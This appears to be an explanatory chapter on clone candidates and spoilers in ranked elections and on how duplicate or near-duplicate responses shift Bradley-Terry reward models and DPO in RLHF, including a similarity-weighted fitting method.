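Delemazure considers only pairs of candidates, which a computer can check one at a time. Larger groups are harder to find. In *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections*, Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues allow each voter to rank up to a fixed number of outsiders among a group's members. They prove that deciding whether such a group of a given size exists is NP-complete, but their algorithm is practical when few outsiders are allowed.

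### One stray ballot is enough

We can extend independence of clones to pairs with a small separation share. If either member of such a pair drops out, the same outsiders must win as before, and the remaining member must win if and only if one of the pair won before. No rule that follows the majority when two alternatives are left can meet this condition, however small a separation share we require. Here is Delemazure's proof of this with 101 voters.

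| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 50 | X, Y, Z |
| 50 | Z, Y, X |
| 1 | X, Z, Y |

Y and Z are perfect clones, and only the last voter separates X from Y. If X wins, Y must win once X drops out, but Z beats Y by 51 to 50. If Y or Z wins, Z must win once Y drops out, but X beats Z by 51 to 50. So every possible winner leads to a contradiction. Adding voters to the two large groups can make the last voter's ballot an arbitrarily small share of the total.

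This failure is less alarming than it sounds, because neither loser is a spoiler. X is the Condorcet winner, so Ranked Pairs and Schulze elect X, and they still elect X if either loser leaves. The condition fails only because it requires Y to win when X leaves, and half the voters rank Y and X at the bottom.

Delemazure therefore tries a weaker axiom, which requires only that at least one member of the pair can drop out without changing which other candidates win or whether a member of the pair wins. This still allows a one-way spoiler effect, where only one of the two would have won without the other, but rules out a mutual one, where either would have won without the other but both lose when they run together.

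Instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze fail even this requirement when there are four or more alternatives. Instant runoff fails it on the following profile, although only the last four of the 401 voters rank another alternative between A and B.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 99 | A, B, C, D |
| 99 | B, A, C, D |
| 99 | D, A, B, C |
| 100 | C, D, A, B |
| 2 | A, D, B, C |
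| 2 | B, D, A, C |

A and B have 101 first places each, C has 100 and D has 99. The rule eliminates D first, and D's ballots go to A. It then eliminates C, and A wins. If B doesn't run, 99 of B's ballots go to A and two go to D. D now has 101 first places, so the rule eliminates C first, C's ballots go to D, and D beats A by 201 to 200. B loses to D in the same way if A doesn't run, so one of the two wins only if both run.

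With three alternatives and a rule that produces a single winner, Ranked Pairs and Schulze always satisfy the weaker axiom, and instant runoff satisfies it whenever the separation share is at most one third. Instant runoff can violate the axiom only if it eliminates the outsider first, which means at most a third of voters rank the outsider first. Because of the limit on the separation share, at most another third rank it between the pair, and at least half of those voters rank the same member of the pair first. Barring ties, a majority therefore prefers that member to the outsider, so it would win if the other member were removed.

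For any number of alternatives, if the number of voters is odd and the Smith set has at most three members, every rule that chooses from the Smith set and ignores alternatives outside it satisfies the weaker axiom. These rules include Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Kemeny.

Most public elections have a Condorcet winner, and so a Smith set of one. *BallotRank* (2026) finds one in 536 of 538 American ranked elections and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones. But only 74% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service had one. Small polls tie more often, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, the results from public elections may not hold for a small group choosing among drafts.

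### Where near-clones turn up

Delemazure's Scottish data come from 1,070 local elections, mostly for three or four council seats, with 3 to 14 candidates each. None had a pair of perfect clones, even though parties often nominated several candidates. The closest pair in each election had an average separation share of 24% and an average gap of 0.44. Candidates from the same party made up 99.4% of the pairs with a separation share of 20% or less. The closest pair from different parties had an average separation share of 45%. A shared party label is a good guide to which candidates Scottish voters rank together, although it was weak evidence in Oregon in 1934.

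Delemazure kept only ballots that ranked every candidate. This excludes voters who ranked only their own party's candidates. They may be the ones who treat those candidates as a unit, so the real separation shares could be lower.

Perfect clones are common where there are few voters. In 48 figure-skating competitions with seven to nine judges each, 46% of the profiles contain a pair of perfect clones. The judges largely agree about who skated well, and if they all submitted the same ranking, any two skaters ranked next to each other would be clones, whether or not they resembled each other in any other way.

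The third collection is the most relevant to AI developers. Tessler and colleagues gathered it to train an AI system that mediates group discussions, and published the work in *Science* in 2024. According to Delemazure, a language model combined the participants' personal opinions on a topic, such as climate change or universal basic income, into several statements meant to represent the group. The participants ranked the statements, and the Schulze rule aggregated the rankings.

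There are 2,581 of these profiles, each with five people and four statements. Perfect clones appear in 943 of them (36.5%), and 47.3% are one swap away from containing some. Random rankings of the same size contain perfect clones only 17.3% of the time, so the small size of the profiles explains only part of the result. In many groups the participants agreed. Delemazure also notes that the statements were often very similar because the model wrote them all from the same opinions. A clone-proof rule such as Schulze's therefore suits the task, whether or not it was chosen for that reason.

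### How four rules cope

Delemazure removed alternatives from all these profiles and recounted them under four rules. The table gives the share of cases that passed each test. The paper's caption labels these as failures, but the text and the perfect scores for clone-proof rules show that they are passes. "Near-clones" here are pairs with a separation share above zero and at most 20%.

| Data | Rule | Near-clone pairs, full axiom | Near-clone pairs, weaker axiom | Profiles with no spoiler |
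|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | Instant runoff | 85% | 96% | 90% |
| Deliberation | Ranked Pairs | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Deliberation | Borda | 71% | 93% | 78% |
| Deliberation | Plurality | 73% | 92% | 74% |
| Scotland | Instant runoff | 94% | 100% | 93% |
| Scotland | Ranked Pairs | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| Scotland | Borda | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| Scotland | Plurality | 84% | 87% | 68% |

Instant runoff and Ranked Pairs passed for all 1,240 pairs of perfect clones in the deliberation data, as they are guaranteed to, while Borda and plurality each failed for about 9% of the pairs. In the skating data, all four rules did well because there was usually a clear winner.

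The theorems therefore make near-clones look more troublesome than they usually are. Near-clones can make instant runoff and Ranked Pairs fail the full axiom, but they seldom do, and failures become rarer as the separation share falls. The weaker axiom is a poor test. In the deliberation data, instant runoff fails it for 5% of pairs with a separation share of 40%, but for only 3% of pairs that nobody ranks side by side. In the second kind of pair, one statement is often near the bottom of every ranking, so removing it changes nothing.

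Plurality had a spoiler in 32% of the Scottish profiles. This is not an estimate of how often spoilers occur in real plurality elections, because Delemazure picked a single winner from ballots cast to fill several seats, and a party competing for one seat would usually nominate only one candidate.

*Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) seems to contradict this table, because Borda most often scored best of five rules on its graded measure of IIA in the Scottish elections. But that measure covers the whole ranking, whereas Delemazure checks only the winner. Borda's ranking may well change little overall even when its winner changes. The comparison also left out Ranked Pairs and every other rule that always elects a Condorcet winner.

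### Spoilers in American elections

Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected 182 instant-runoff elections with no first-round majority and found spoilers in three, or 1.6%. At least another 100 elections had a first-round majority, in which case removing losers cannot change the result, so the rate over all elections is about 1%. Their search was not exhaustive, because a race with 35 candidates, as in Minneapolis in 2013, has billions of subsets of losers that could be removed.

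One of the three is the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, which the previous section described in simplified form. On the real ballots, the Democrat would have beaten the Progressive by 4,067 to 3,477 if the Republican had not run, so the Republican was the spoiler. The Democrat and the Progressive were near-clones. Of the 6,521 voters who ranked at least two of these three candidates, 1,138 put the Republican between the other two, a separation share of 17%.

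The second was a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis, which had a majority cycle. Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037, Arab beat Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635. Worlobah won, but would have lost to Gordon if Arab had not run. When there is a cycle like this, any rule that follows the majority when only two candidates run has a spoiler (see the section on Arrow).

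The third was Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022. The sitting member, Don Young, had died, and the state was using ranked ballots for the first time (*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls*, 2026). The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich.

Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, reconstructed the count. Peltola had 75,799 first places, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810, so the rule eliminated Begich. Of Begich's voters, 27,053 had ranked Palin second, 15,467 had ranked Peltola second, and 11,290 had ranked nobody else. Peltola won the final round. The head-to-head results were:

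| Contest | Votes |
|---|---|
| Begich against Peltola | 87,859 to 79,451 |
| Begich against Palin | 101,217 to 63,618 |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 |

Begich was the Condorcet winner but had the fewest first-place votes. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) observes that, with three candidates, this is the only way instant runoff can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. Palin lost head-to-head to both other candidates and was a spoiler, because Begich would have won without her.

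Begich and Palin were also near-clones. Of the 132,273 voters who ranked at least two candidates, only 19,119 put Peltola between them, a separation share of 14%. If the 15,467 of them who ranked Begich first and Peltola second had put Palin second instead, Palin would have won the seat for the Republicans. The result doesn't violate the weaker axiom, since Peltola would still have won without Begich. It was a one-way spoiler effect that kept the state's majority-preferred candidate from winning.

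Voters had a chance to react three months later, when the same three candidates ran for the full term, along with a fourth who got less than 2%. Palin again finished ahead of Begich, by about 5,000 votes, but this time Peltola was the Condorcet winner and the election had no spoiler.

Instant runoff also produces fewer spoilers than plurality in larger collections of elections. The *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* by the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy (IMD) covers about 4,000 ranked elections, roughly half of them political, and finds that instant runoff and Condorcet methods are the least prone to spoilers. The two nearly always elected the same person. Volić (2025), in *New study finds a more effective way to hold US elections*, reports that plurality produced spoilers up to 15 times as often as ranked choice voting.

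### Adding copies to Scottish ballots

Scottish councils fill several seats at once by the single transferable vote (STV), the multi-winner form of instant runoff. Candidates who reach a quota win, and their surplus votes pass to the next candidates on the ballots. Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2024) recounted 999 of these elections with each loser removed in turn, in *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*. They then added a copy of each candidate next to the original on every ballot that ranked that candidate.

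| Rule | Elections with a spoiler | Elections where an inferior copy wins a loser a seat | Elections where an equal copy costs a winner their seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish STV | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Meek STV | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Most first places | 105 | 0 | 793 |
| Borda, generous to unranked candidates | 165 | 770 | 0 |
| Borda, no points for unranked candidates | 44 | 223 | 104 |

Meek STV is a version of STV that recalculates the quota as ballots run out of ranked candidates. An inferior copy is ranked just below the original on every ballot, while an equal copy is ranked above it on about half. The last two columns count elections where copying at least one candidate has the stated effect.

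As the theory predicts, the copies split the vote under plurality and team with the original under Borda. In the generous version of Borda, teaming could win a seat for at least one losing candidate in 77% of the elections.

The real spoilers follow a similar pattern. In 97% of the cases where a spoiler decided a seat under the most-first-places rule, the spoiler's supporters preferred the candidate who lost out, which is ordinary vote-splitting. Under the generous Borda count the figure was 6%, because the spoiler had usually helped a candidate those supporters liked.

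Under Scottish STV, 4.9% of elections had spoilers, a higher rate than under instant runoff in America, though the spoilers affected only 1.4% of seats. Vote-splitting explains some of these spoilers, and the mechanics of filling several seats explain others. In one Edinburgh ward in 2022, removing any of the six losers would have changed who won, partly because the winners would have passed on a different number of surplus votes. In a Highland ward in 2012, two candidates were about a hundredth of a vote apart at the decisive stage, so almost any change could have reversed the result. Brubach and colleagues found that 15 of the 66 spoilers disappeared when they kept the original quota.

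### What the ballots leave out

Many voters do not rank everyone. In Alaska, 30% ranked only one of the three candidates, and nobody knows which of the other two they would have chosen. Begich's lead of 8,408 over Peltola therefore counts only voters who expressed a preference between the two. Sometimes the law prevents a full ranking. Minneapolis lets voters rank only three candidates, and in 72 of the 182 American elections voters could not have ranked the whole field. Dickerson, Martin and McCune show in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* that such a limit can change the winner. The two Borda rows above use the same ballots and differ only in how they score unranked candidates, yet one has nearly four times as many elections with a spoiler as the other.

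Ballots also don't record opinions about people who never ran. Al Gross, an independent, qualified for the Alaska election but withdrew before it was held, so we can't determine from the ballots whether Gross would have been a spoiler. Candidates and parties consider the voting rule when they decide who will run. A low rate of spoilers may therefore mean that a rule is robust, or that people who expected to split the vote stayed out. Brubach and colleagues note that no Scottish party nominated as many candidates as there were seats. Their artificial copies of candidates partly make up for the missing ones, but this method assumes that everyone would rank the original candidates just as before.

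## How do clones change a learned reward model?

The recounts of Scottish ballots showed how often copies can change a result under Borda's rule. The standard way of fitting a reward model also ranks responses by their Borda scores, so copies can change which response the model scores highest.

### Why the fitted scores follow Borda's order

Take one prompt with a fixed list of responses. Suppose developers know the exact share of annotators, $p(x \succ y)$, who prefer $x$ to $y$ for every pair, that every pair counts equally, and that each response can receive any score at all. Writing $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the Bradley–Terry fit minimises

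$$L(r) = -\sum_{x \neq y} p(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big)$$

If we raise the score of one response $x$ slightly, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x)} = \sum_{y \neq x} \Big[\sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) - p(x \succ y)\Big]$$

At the best scores this rate is zero for every response, so

$$\sum_{y \neq x} p(x \succ y) = \sum_{y \neq x} \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big)$$

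The left side is the Borda score of $x$, and the right side is the score $x$ would have if the model's predictions were correct. The fitted model therefore reproduces every response's Borda score, even if its predictions for the individual contests are all wrong.

The second step shows that a higher total means a higher reward. Adding ½ to both sides, as if each response also tied with itself, turns the right side into $f(r(x))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$ and the sum covers all the responses, including $x$. Since $f$ is the same for every response and increases with $t$, $x$ has a higher Borda score than $y$ exactly when it has a higher reward.

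In the running example with 100 annotators, the Borda scores are 112 for A, 110 for C and 78 for B. If we set B's reward to 0, the fit gives A a reward of about 0.46 and C about 0.43.

| Contest | Annotators' count | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 52 to 48 | 61 to 39 |
| A against C | 60 to 40 | 51 to 49 |
| C against B | 70 to 30 | 61 to 39 |

All three predictions are about nine points off, but they add up to the right totals. They turn A's clear win over C into almost a tie.

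Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between the two totals to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, all assuming that the Bradley–Terry model was true. Anderson and colleagues later stated the result about rankings in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell brought that result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), where they also mention similar results from 2014 by Rajkumar and Agarwal.

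Procaccia and colleagues add a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x r(x)^2$, because otherwise a response that everyone prefers would get a reward infinitely higher than the rest. They show that, with the penalty, the observed total for each response $x$ equals the predicted total plus $\lambda r(x)$. This sum also increases with $r(x)$, so ranking the responses by reward still gives the Borda order.

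Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the theorem to any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. Disagreement between people is one example, and differences in the question annotators are asked are another. Anthropic collected some comparisons by asking which response was more helpful and others by asking which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both sets merges the two standards by Borda's rule, even if all annotators agree on which responses are more helpful and which are less harmful. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that this merging happens even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

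### The average depends on the sample

A Borda score is an average over the other responses, so it depends on which other responses are in the data. Halpern and colleagues define the score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as the chance that a random annotator prefers $y$ to a response drawn from $D_x$, the distribution that supplies the comparisons for $x$. If developers sample some answers more often, those answers count for more in the average.

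In the running example, suppose B makes up a share $w$ of the sampled responses and A and C make up the rest. Counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie, A gains 0.1 on C for each comparison with A or C and loses 0.18 for each comparison with B. A scores higher than C only if $0.1(1-w) > 0.18w$, so $w$ must be below 5/14, or about 36%. If all three responses are sampled equally, B's share is one third, just under this limit.

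The equivalence with the ordinary Borda score also requires the dataset to contain equally many comparisons of every pair. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that RLHF's solution is sensitive to which comparisons the dataset contains. The twelve-voter cycle from the first section, in which P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, is an extreme case. If the dataset leaves out the comparison between P and R, the fitted model reproduces the other two results exactly and ranks P first. Leaving out P against Q instead puts Q first, and leaving out Q against R puts R first.

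### Adding a second B

We now add an exact copy of B to the running example. Annotators split 50 to 50 between B and its copy, and every other count stays the same.

| Response | Borda score with one B | Reward | Borda score with two Bs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 + 60 = 112 | 0.46 | 52 + 52 + 60 = 164 | 0.37 |
| C | 70 + 40 = 110 | 0.43 | 70 + 70 + 40 = 180 | 0.53 |
| B (each copy) | 48 + 30 = 78 | 0 | 48 + 30 + 50 = 128 | 0 |

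The reward model now scores C above A. It predicts that 54 in 100 annotators would choose C over A, but 60 would actually choose A, which is still the Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves the general result that the response RLHF favours need not be the Condorcet winner. In this example, adding one copy of the least popular response is enough to cause this.

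An earlier section called this effect crowding. Copying B doesn't help B, but it moves the win from A to C, because C beats B by much more than A does. As more copies are added, C's lead over A grows toward 0.77, the lead we would get by looking only at how A and C do against B. Copying A or C instead would leave A in first place.

Adding copies that annotators consistently like less can instead move the original up the ranking. Suppose developers add two slightly worse versions of B, and all 100 annotators prefer the original to both. B then scores 278, C 250 and A 216. The reward model would rank B first, although B loses to both A and C. This is the teaming effect from Borda elections.

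Copies would have no effect if the Bradley–Terry model fitted the annotators' choices perfectly. Suppose 60% still preferred A to C and 70% still preferred C to B, but about 78% preferred A to B. One set of scores would then reproduce all three percentages. It would also fit the data with any number of evenly matched copies, apart from a small distortion caused by the penalty. When no set of scores fits all the choices, copies change the rewards because they change how much each error counts in the fit. So the risk is greatest on questions where people want different things.

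### Nearly identical texts

Procaccia and colleagues extend independence of clones to the approximate clones described in the first section, and measure closeness by the distance between embeddings. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every list of responses $M$ and every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ with the following property. If we add a response $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of some $x$ in $M$, the old rewards $r$ and the new rewards $r'$ satisfy

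$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r'(z) - r(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } z \in M$$

The first condition requires the two near-copies to get almost the same reward. The second requires that no old response's reward change by much. This is stricter than independence of clones for voting rules, which only protects the winner, but it applies only to representative data, in which the recorded shares match those of the whole population. With few comparisons, a new response may bring useful information, and the rewards ought to change.

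Procaccia and colleagues also assume that each annotator's own reward varies smoothly with the text. If annotator $i$ has reward function $r_i^*$, there must be a constant $K$ such that

$$|r_i^*(x) - r_i^*(y)| \le K\,\lVert x - y \rVert$$

They also assume that annotators choose with Bradley–Terry randomness, so a person who values two responses almost equally picks each about half the time. Together these assumptions exclude the case of the two inferior Bs, in which everyone reliably noticed a small difference. The smoothness assumption is doubtful for texts where one word, such as "not", reverses the meaning. $K$ then has to be enormous, so two texts must be extremely close to count as interchangeable.

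The standard fit with the penalty is not robust in this sense. Procaccia and colleagues prove this using an example with three types of annotator and three responses, called X, Y and Z. The numbers in the table are weights, and an annotator comparing two responses picks each with probability proportional to its weight.

| Share of annotators | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 10 | 1 | 100 |
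| 30% | 1 | 100 | 10 |

On average, X beats Y by 64 to 36, Y beats Z by 64 to 36, and Z beats X by 55 to 45. The Borda scores are 109 for X, 100 for Y and 91 for Z. If we add an exact copy of Z, X's score rises to 154 but Y's rises to 164, so Y overtakes X.

By the Borda theorem, X had the higher reward before and Y has it afterwards, so at least one of those two rewards must have changed by more than half of X's original lead. The second condition therefore fails for small $\delta$, and choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$ cannot help because the copy is at distance zero from Z.

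Developers could handle exact copies of a response by pooling their comparisons and counting them as those of one response. Procaccia and colleagues argue that such preprocessing cannot give the full guarantee for near-copies. For example, a rule that merges all responses within some cutoff distance can give a different result when a new wording falls just inside the cutoff. They propose weighting each response by how distinctive it is. Their proof shows that a harmful population exists, but not how often real annotators resemble one.

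### From rewards to the model's answers

Training ideally turns a starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ into

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C a third of the time each, and $\beta$ is 10. With the rewards from the original data, the trained model gives A about 56% of the time, C 43% and B less than 1%. With the rewards from the data with two Bs, it gives A about 16% of the time and C 83%. The starting model is the same in both cases, though in the second, B's third is split between its two wordings.

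If all the wordings of an answer have the same reward, dividing the answer's starting probability among them doesn't change their combined probability after training. But their combined starting probability may be high because there are many ways to phrase the answer. Suppose the starting model gives some version of B 98% of the time and A and C 1% each. Even with the original rewards, the trained model would give a version of B about 36% of the time, although B has the lowest reward.

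In that case, stronger optimisation (a larger $\beta$) or a different starting model would help, but making the reward model robust to clones would not, because the reward model is not the source of the problem. A high reward raises an answer's probability relative to the starting model, but does not by itself make the answer common. In Halpern and colleagues' formulation, the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is larger for answers with higher Borda scores.

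In practice the two effects often occur together, because developers tend to sample the responses for comparison from the starting model. If 98% of those samples are versions of B, B's share is far above the 36% limit, and C also gets a higher reward than A.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model first. It uses the same Bradley–Terry loss, but the score of a response is

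$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

If the language model can represent any distribution over the responses, the best such scores are the same as before, up to a constant. The trained model is then the same too, and a second B would again cut A's share from 56% to 16%. So leaving out the reward model does not remove the clone effect. The two methods can differ in real training runs, which use limited data and stop before reaching the optimum.

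### Majority labels and single labels

Sometimes developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems use such labels. This replaces every share above one half with 1 and every share below it with 0. The sum on the left of the Borda equation becomes the number of head-to-head majorities a response wins, and ranking responses by that number is essentially Copeland's rule. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves this equivalence and recommends keeping only the majority's choice because the resulting ranking always puts a Condorcet winner first.

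It solves the problem in the running example. With one copy of B, A wins both its contests, and with two copies it wins all three, so it stays ahead of C. But the data no longer record the size of each majority, so A's 52 to 48 win over B counts the same as a unanimous one.

But clones can still change the result under Copeland's rule when there is a cycle, as an earlier section showed. In the twelve-voter cycle, P, Q and R each win one contest, so the fit gives them equal rewards. If we add an evenly matched copy of Q, P has two wins, each Q has one win and a tie, and R has one win, so P gets the highest reward. Copying R would put Q first and copying P would put R first, so someone who can add one copy can choose the winner.

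Xiao and colleagues also ask why RLHF works well in practice if it can miss a Condorcet winner. They answer that developers usually have only one annotator judge each pair, so each recorded share is 0 or 1, as with majority labels. They prove that in that case the ordinary fit ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever the data contain one.

However, the theorem is about the winner in the recorded labels, which may not be the winner among all the annotators. Suppose a different random annotator judges each pair in the running example. A wins both of its contests, and so the guarantee covers it, with probability 0.52 × 0.60, or about 31%. C wins both of its contests 28% of the time and B 14%, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 26%.

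Copies also bring back the averaging across people. If the data contain 20 versions of B and a different person judges each pair, A would win about 11 of its 21 comparisons on average, and C about 14. Each label is 0 or 1, but an option's total wins approximate its Borda score.

If one person ranks the whole list for a prompt, as in the OpenAI procedure that Xiao and colleagues quote, there is no disagreement to average. An unrestricted fit to that prompt alone would return the person's ranking, with or without copies. But one reward model is trained on all prompts, and if different people judge similar prompts, it will still merge their preferences.

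### When the reward function is restricted

In the Borda theorem, each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes all scores with one shared function, which is how it can score new responses. The simplest such function is linear, $r(y) = \langle \theta, \phi(y) \rangle$, where the embedding $\phi(y)$ is fixed and developers learn only the vector $\theta$.

This restriction can violate even unanimity, the requirement that a response everybody prefers get the higher reward. Borda's rule satisfies unanimity, but Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss, can violate it.

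This can happen with just one annotator, as in an example adapted from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Three responses lie in a plane, with J at (1, 0), K at (0, 0) and L at (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator scores them with the vector (0.5, 1), which gives J 0.5, L 0.05 and K 0. If we fit $\theta$ to the annotator's comparisons but require it to have length 1, pointing it almost entirely along the first axis reduces the loss most, because J is far from both K and L in that direction. L then gets a reward of about −0.09 and K gets 0, so the fit ranks K above L even though the annotator prefers L.

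Because length is limited, the long comparisons leave little of it for the others. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement between annotators has a similar effect even without an explicit limit, because the loss then penalises large reward gaps in either direction.

The proof by Ge and colleagues starts with three responses that two groups of annotators rank in opposite orders, and adds a near-copy of each to form three clusters. Everyone prefers one of the copies to its original. But the comparisons between clusters determine the direction of $\theta$, and in that direction the original scores higher than the copy. (*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, a 2026 paper by Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, points out a wrong value in this proof, which is easy to correct.) Hollender and Kraiczy show that one near-copy is enough. With only the three original responses,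 which do not lie on a line, a linear reward could produce any differences between scores, and unanimity would hold.

The two responses that the model ranks in the wrong order are very close together in the embedding, so their rewards are close too. If they were paraphrases, the mistake would hardly matter. It matters more when two responses are close in the embedding but differ in an important way, which is also when everyone is likely to agree on which is better.

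Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with two more flexible kinds of function, polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. Their polynomial example needs $d(d+1)+2$ responses for degree $d$, so it does not show that a large reward model would fail on a typical dataset. They also prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear fit satisfies unanimity if the comparisons point equally in all directions and have equal lengths. Clusters of near-copies violate that condition because they create many short comparisons within a cluster and many similar long ones between clusters.

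Ge and colleagues prove that any linear method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes violate unanimity, ranking a response below one that it unanimously beats. Their alternative never does this. It ranks responses from the top down, each time choosing the one with the highest Copeland score that a linear reward allows in that position. When a linear reward can produce Copeland's ranking, the method returns that ranking, so it has the same weakness to copies as Copeland when majority preferences form a cycle.

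Nasipuri and colleagues instead let each response's reward deviate a little from the linear formula, and look for the smallest total deviation at which the rewards satisfy unanimity and agree with the majority where there is no cycle. The deviations can't be used on new responses, so in practice they keep only the linear part, which they fit with an added penalty for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of deliberations, this fit had 16% fewer violations than the ordinary linear fit.

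The embedding also determines which responses the reward model can tell apart. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the embedding gets more detailed. The other comes from preferences that no single set of scores can fit, such as cycles, and it tends to grow because a more detailed embedding reveals more of them. On jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the lowest total was often at an intermediate level of detail. The paper also extends the analysis to DPO.

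A coarse embedding gives near-copies the same reward, which meets only the first condition in the definition of robustness to clones. If the embedding places both Bs at the same point, they share one score, but every comparison with either of them still enters the loss. The fit is the same as if developers had sampled B twice as often, and C still scores higher than A.

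## Can weighting responses by similarity remove the effect?

Copies change the rewards because the standard fit treats every wording of an answer as a separate opponent. Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response in proportion to how distinctive it is, so that several wordings of one answer share the weight a single wording would get.

The method needs a response space $S$, a region of the embedding space that stands for all possible responses. If $M$ is the list of responses in the data, the weight $w(y)$ of a response $y$ is the share of $S$ that lies nearer to $y$ than to any other response in $M$. (Points at equal distance from several responses count evenly towards each, so the weights add up to 1.) The weighted fit minimises

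$$-\sum_{x,y \in M} w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x \succ y)\,\log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{x\in M} w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

A comparison between two isolated responses gets much more weight than one between two responses from crowded parts of the space. If the responses divide the space equally, weighting gives the same result as the standard fit.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with three responses at corners of a unit square. They then add a fourth at (0.9, 1), a near-copy of the response at (1, 1).

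| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | not on the list | 0.395 |

Nearly all of the new response's weight comes from the response it resembles. Together the two have a weight of 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the original alone, and the other two responses lose only a little.

In the running example with 100 annotators, adding a second B put C ahead of A. If each copy of B has half the weight of A or C, A's total is 26 + 26 + 60 = 112 and C's is 35 + 35 + 40 = 110, the same as with one B. The rewards also return to 0.46 for A, 0.43 for C and 0 for both copies of B, so A leads again.

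### Why a near-copy changes so little

Procaccia and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions in the previous section, the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones. The proof depends on the combined weight of a response and its near-copy staying close to the weight the response had alone. Apart from the part of the original's region that it takes over, the copy gains only thin strips along the borders with other responses, and these strips shrink to nothing as the copy approaches the original. In the square, a copy at distance 0.1 raises the combined weight from 0.375 to 0.42, but a copy at distance 0.01 raises it only to 0.38.

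The two rewards must also be close. At the minimum, every response $x$ satisfies a weighted version of the Borda equation:

$$\sum_{y} w(y)\,p(x \succ y) = \lambda\, r(x) + \sum_{y} w(y)\,\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)$$

The left side is a weighted Borda score. It is nearly the same for a response and its near-copy because annotators value the two about equally. The right side increases by at least $\lambda$ for each unit increase in $r(x)$, so two responses with nearly equal left sides must have nearly equal rewards.

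The pair therefore acts almost like a single response with the combined weight, which is close to the old weight, so the new fit solves nearly the same equations as the old one. The penalty makes the loss curve upwards in every direction, so a small change in the equations can move the solution only slightly.

(The published proof takes a different route and has a small gap. One step uses the smallest weight on the original list, although a near-copy can leave one member of the pair with almost no weight, as happened to (1, 1). The weighted Borda equation gets around this, so the theorem stands.)

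The guarantee limits how far each reward can move, but two responses that were almost tied can still switch order. In the running example, A leads C by only 0.03, so a small change could reverse them.

### The "Describe Paris" experiment

Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on generated text. They used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. They then used the same model to simulate three types of annotator choosing between pairs of descriptions.

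| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

The first dataset drew its descriptions equally from the three topics. The second added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, so roughly half of its descriptions were about eating. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons between newly written texts. Procaccia and colleagues converted the texts to embeddings, reduced these to 1,500 dimensions, and trained small neural networks on them with the standard loss and with the weighted loss. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

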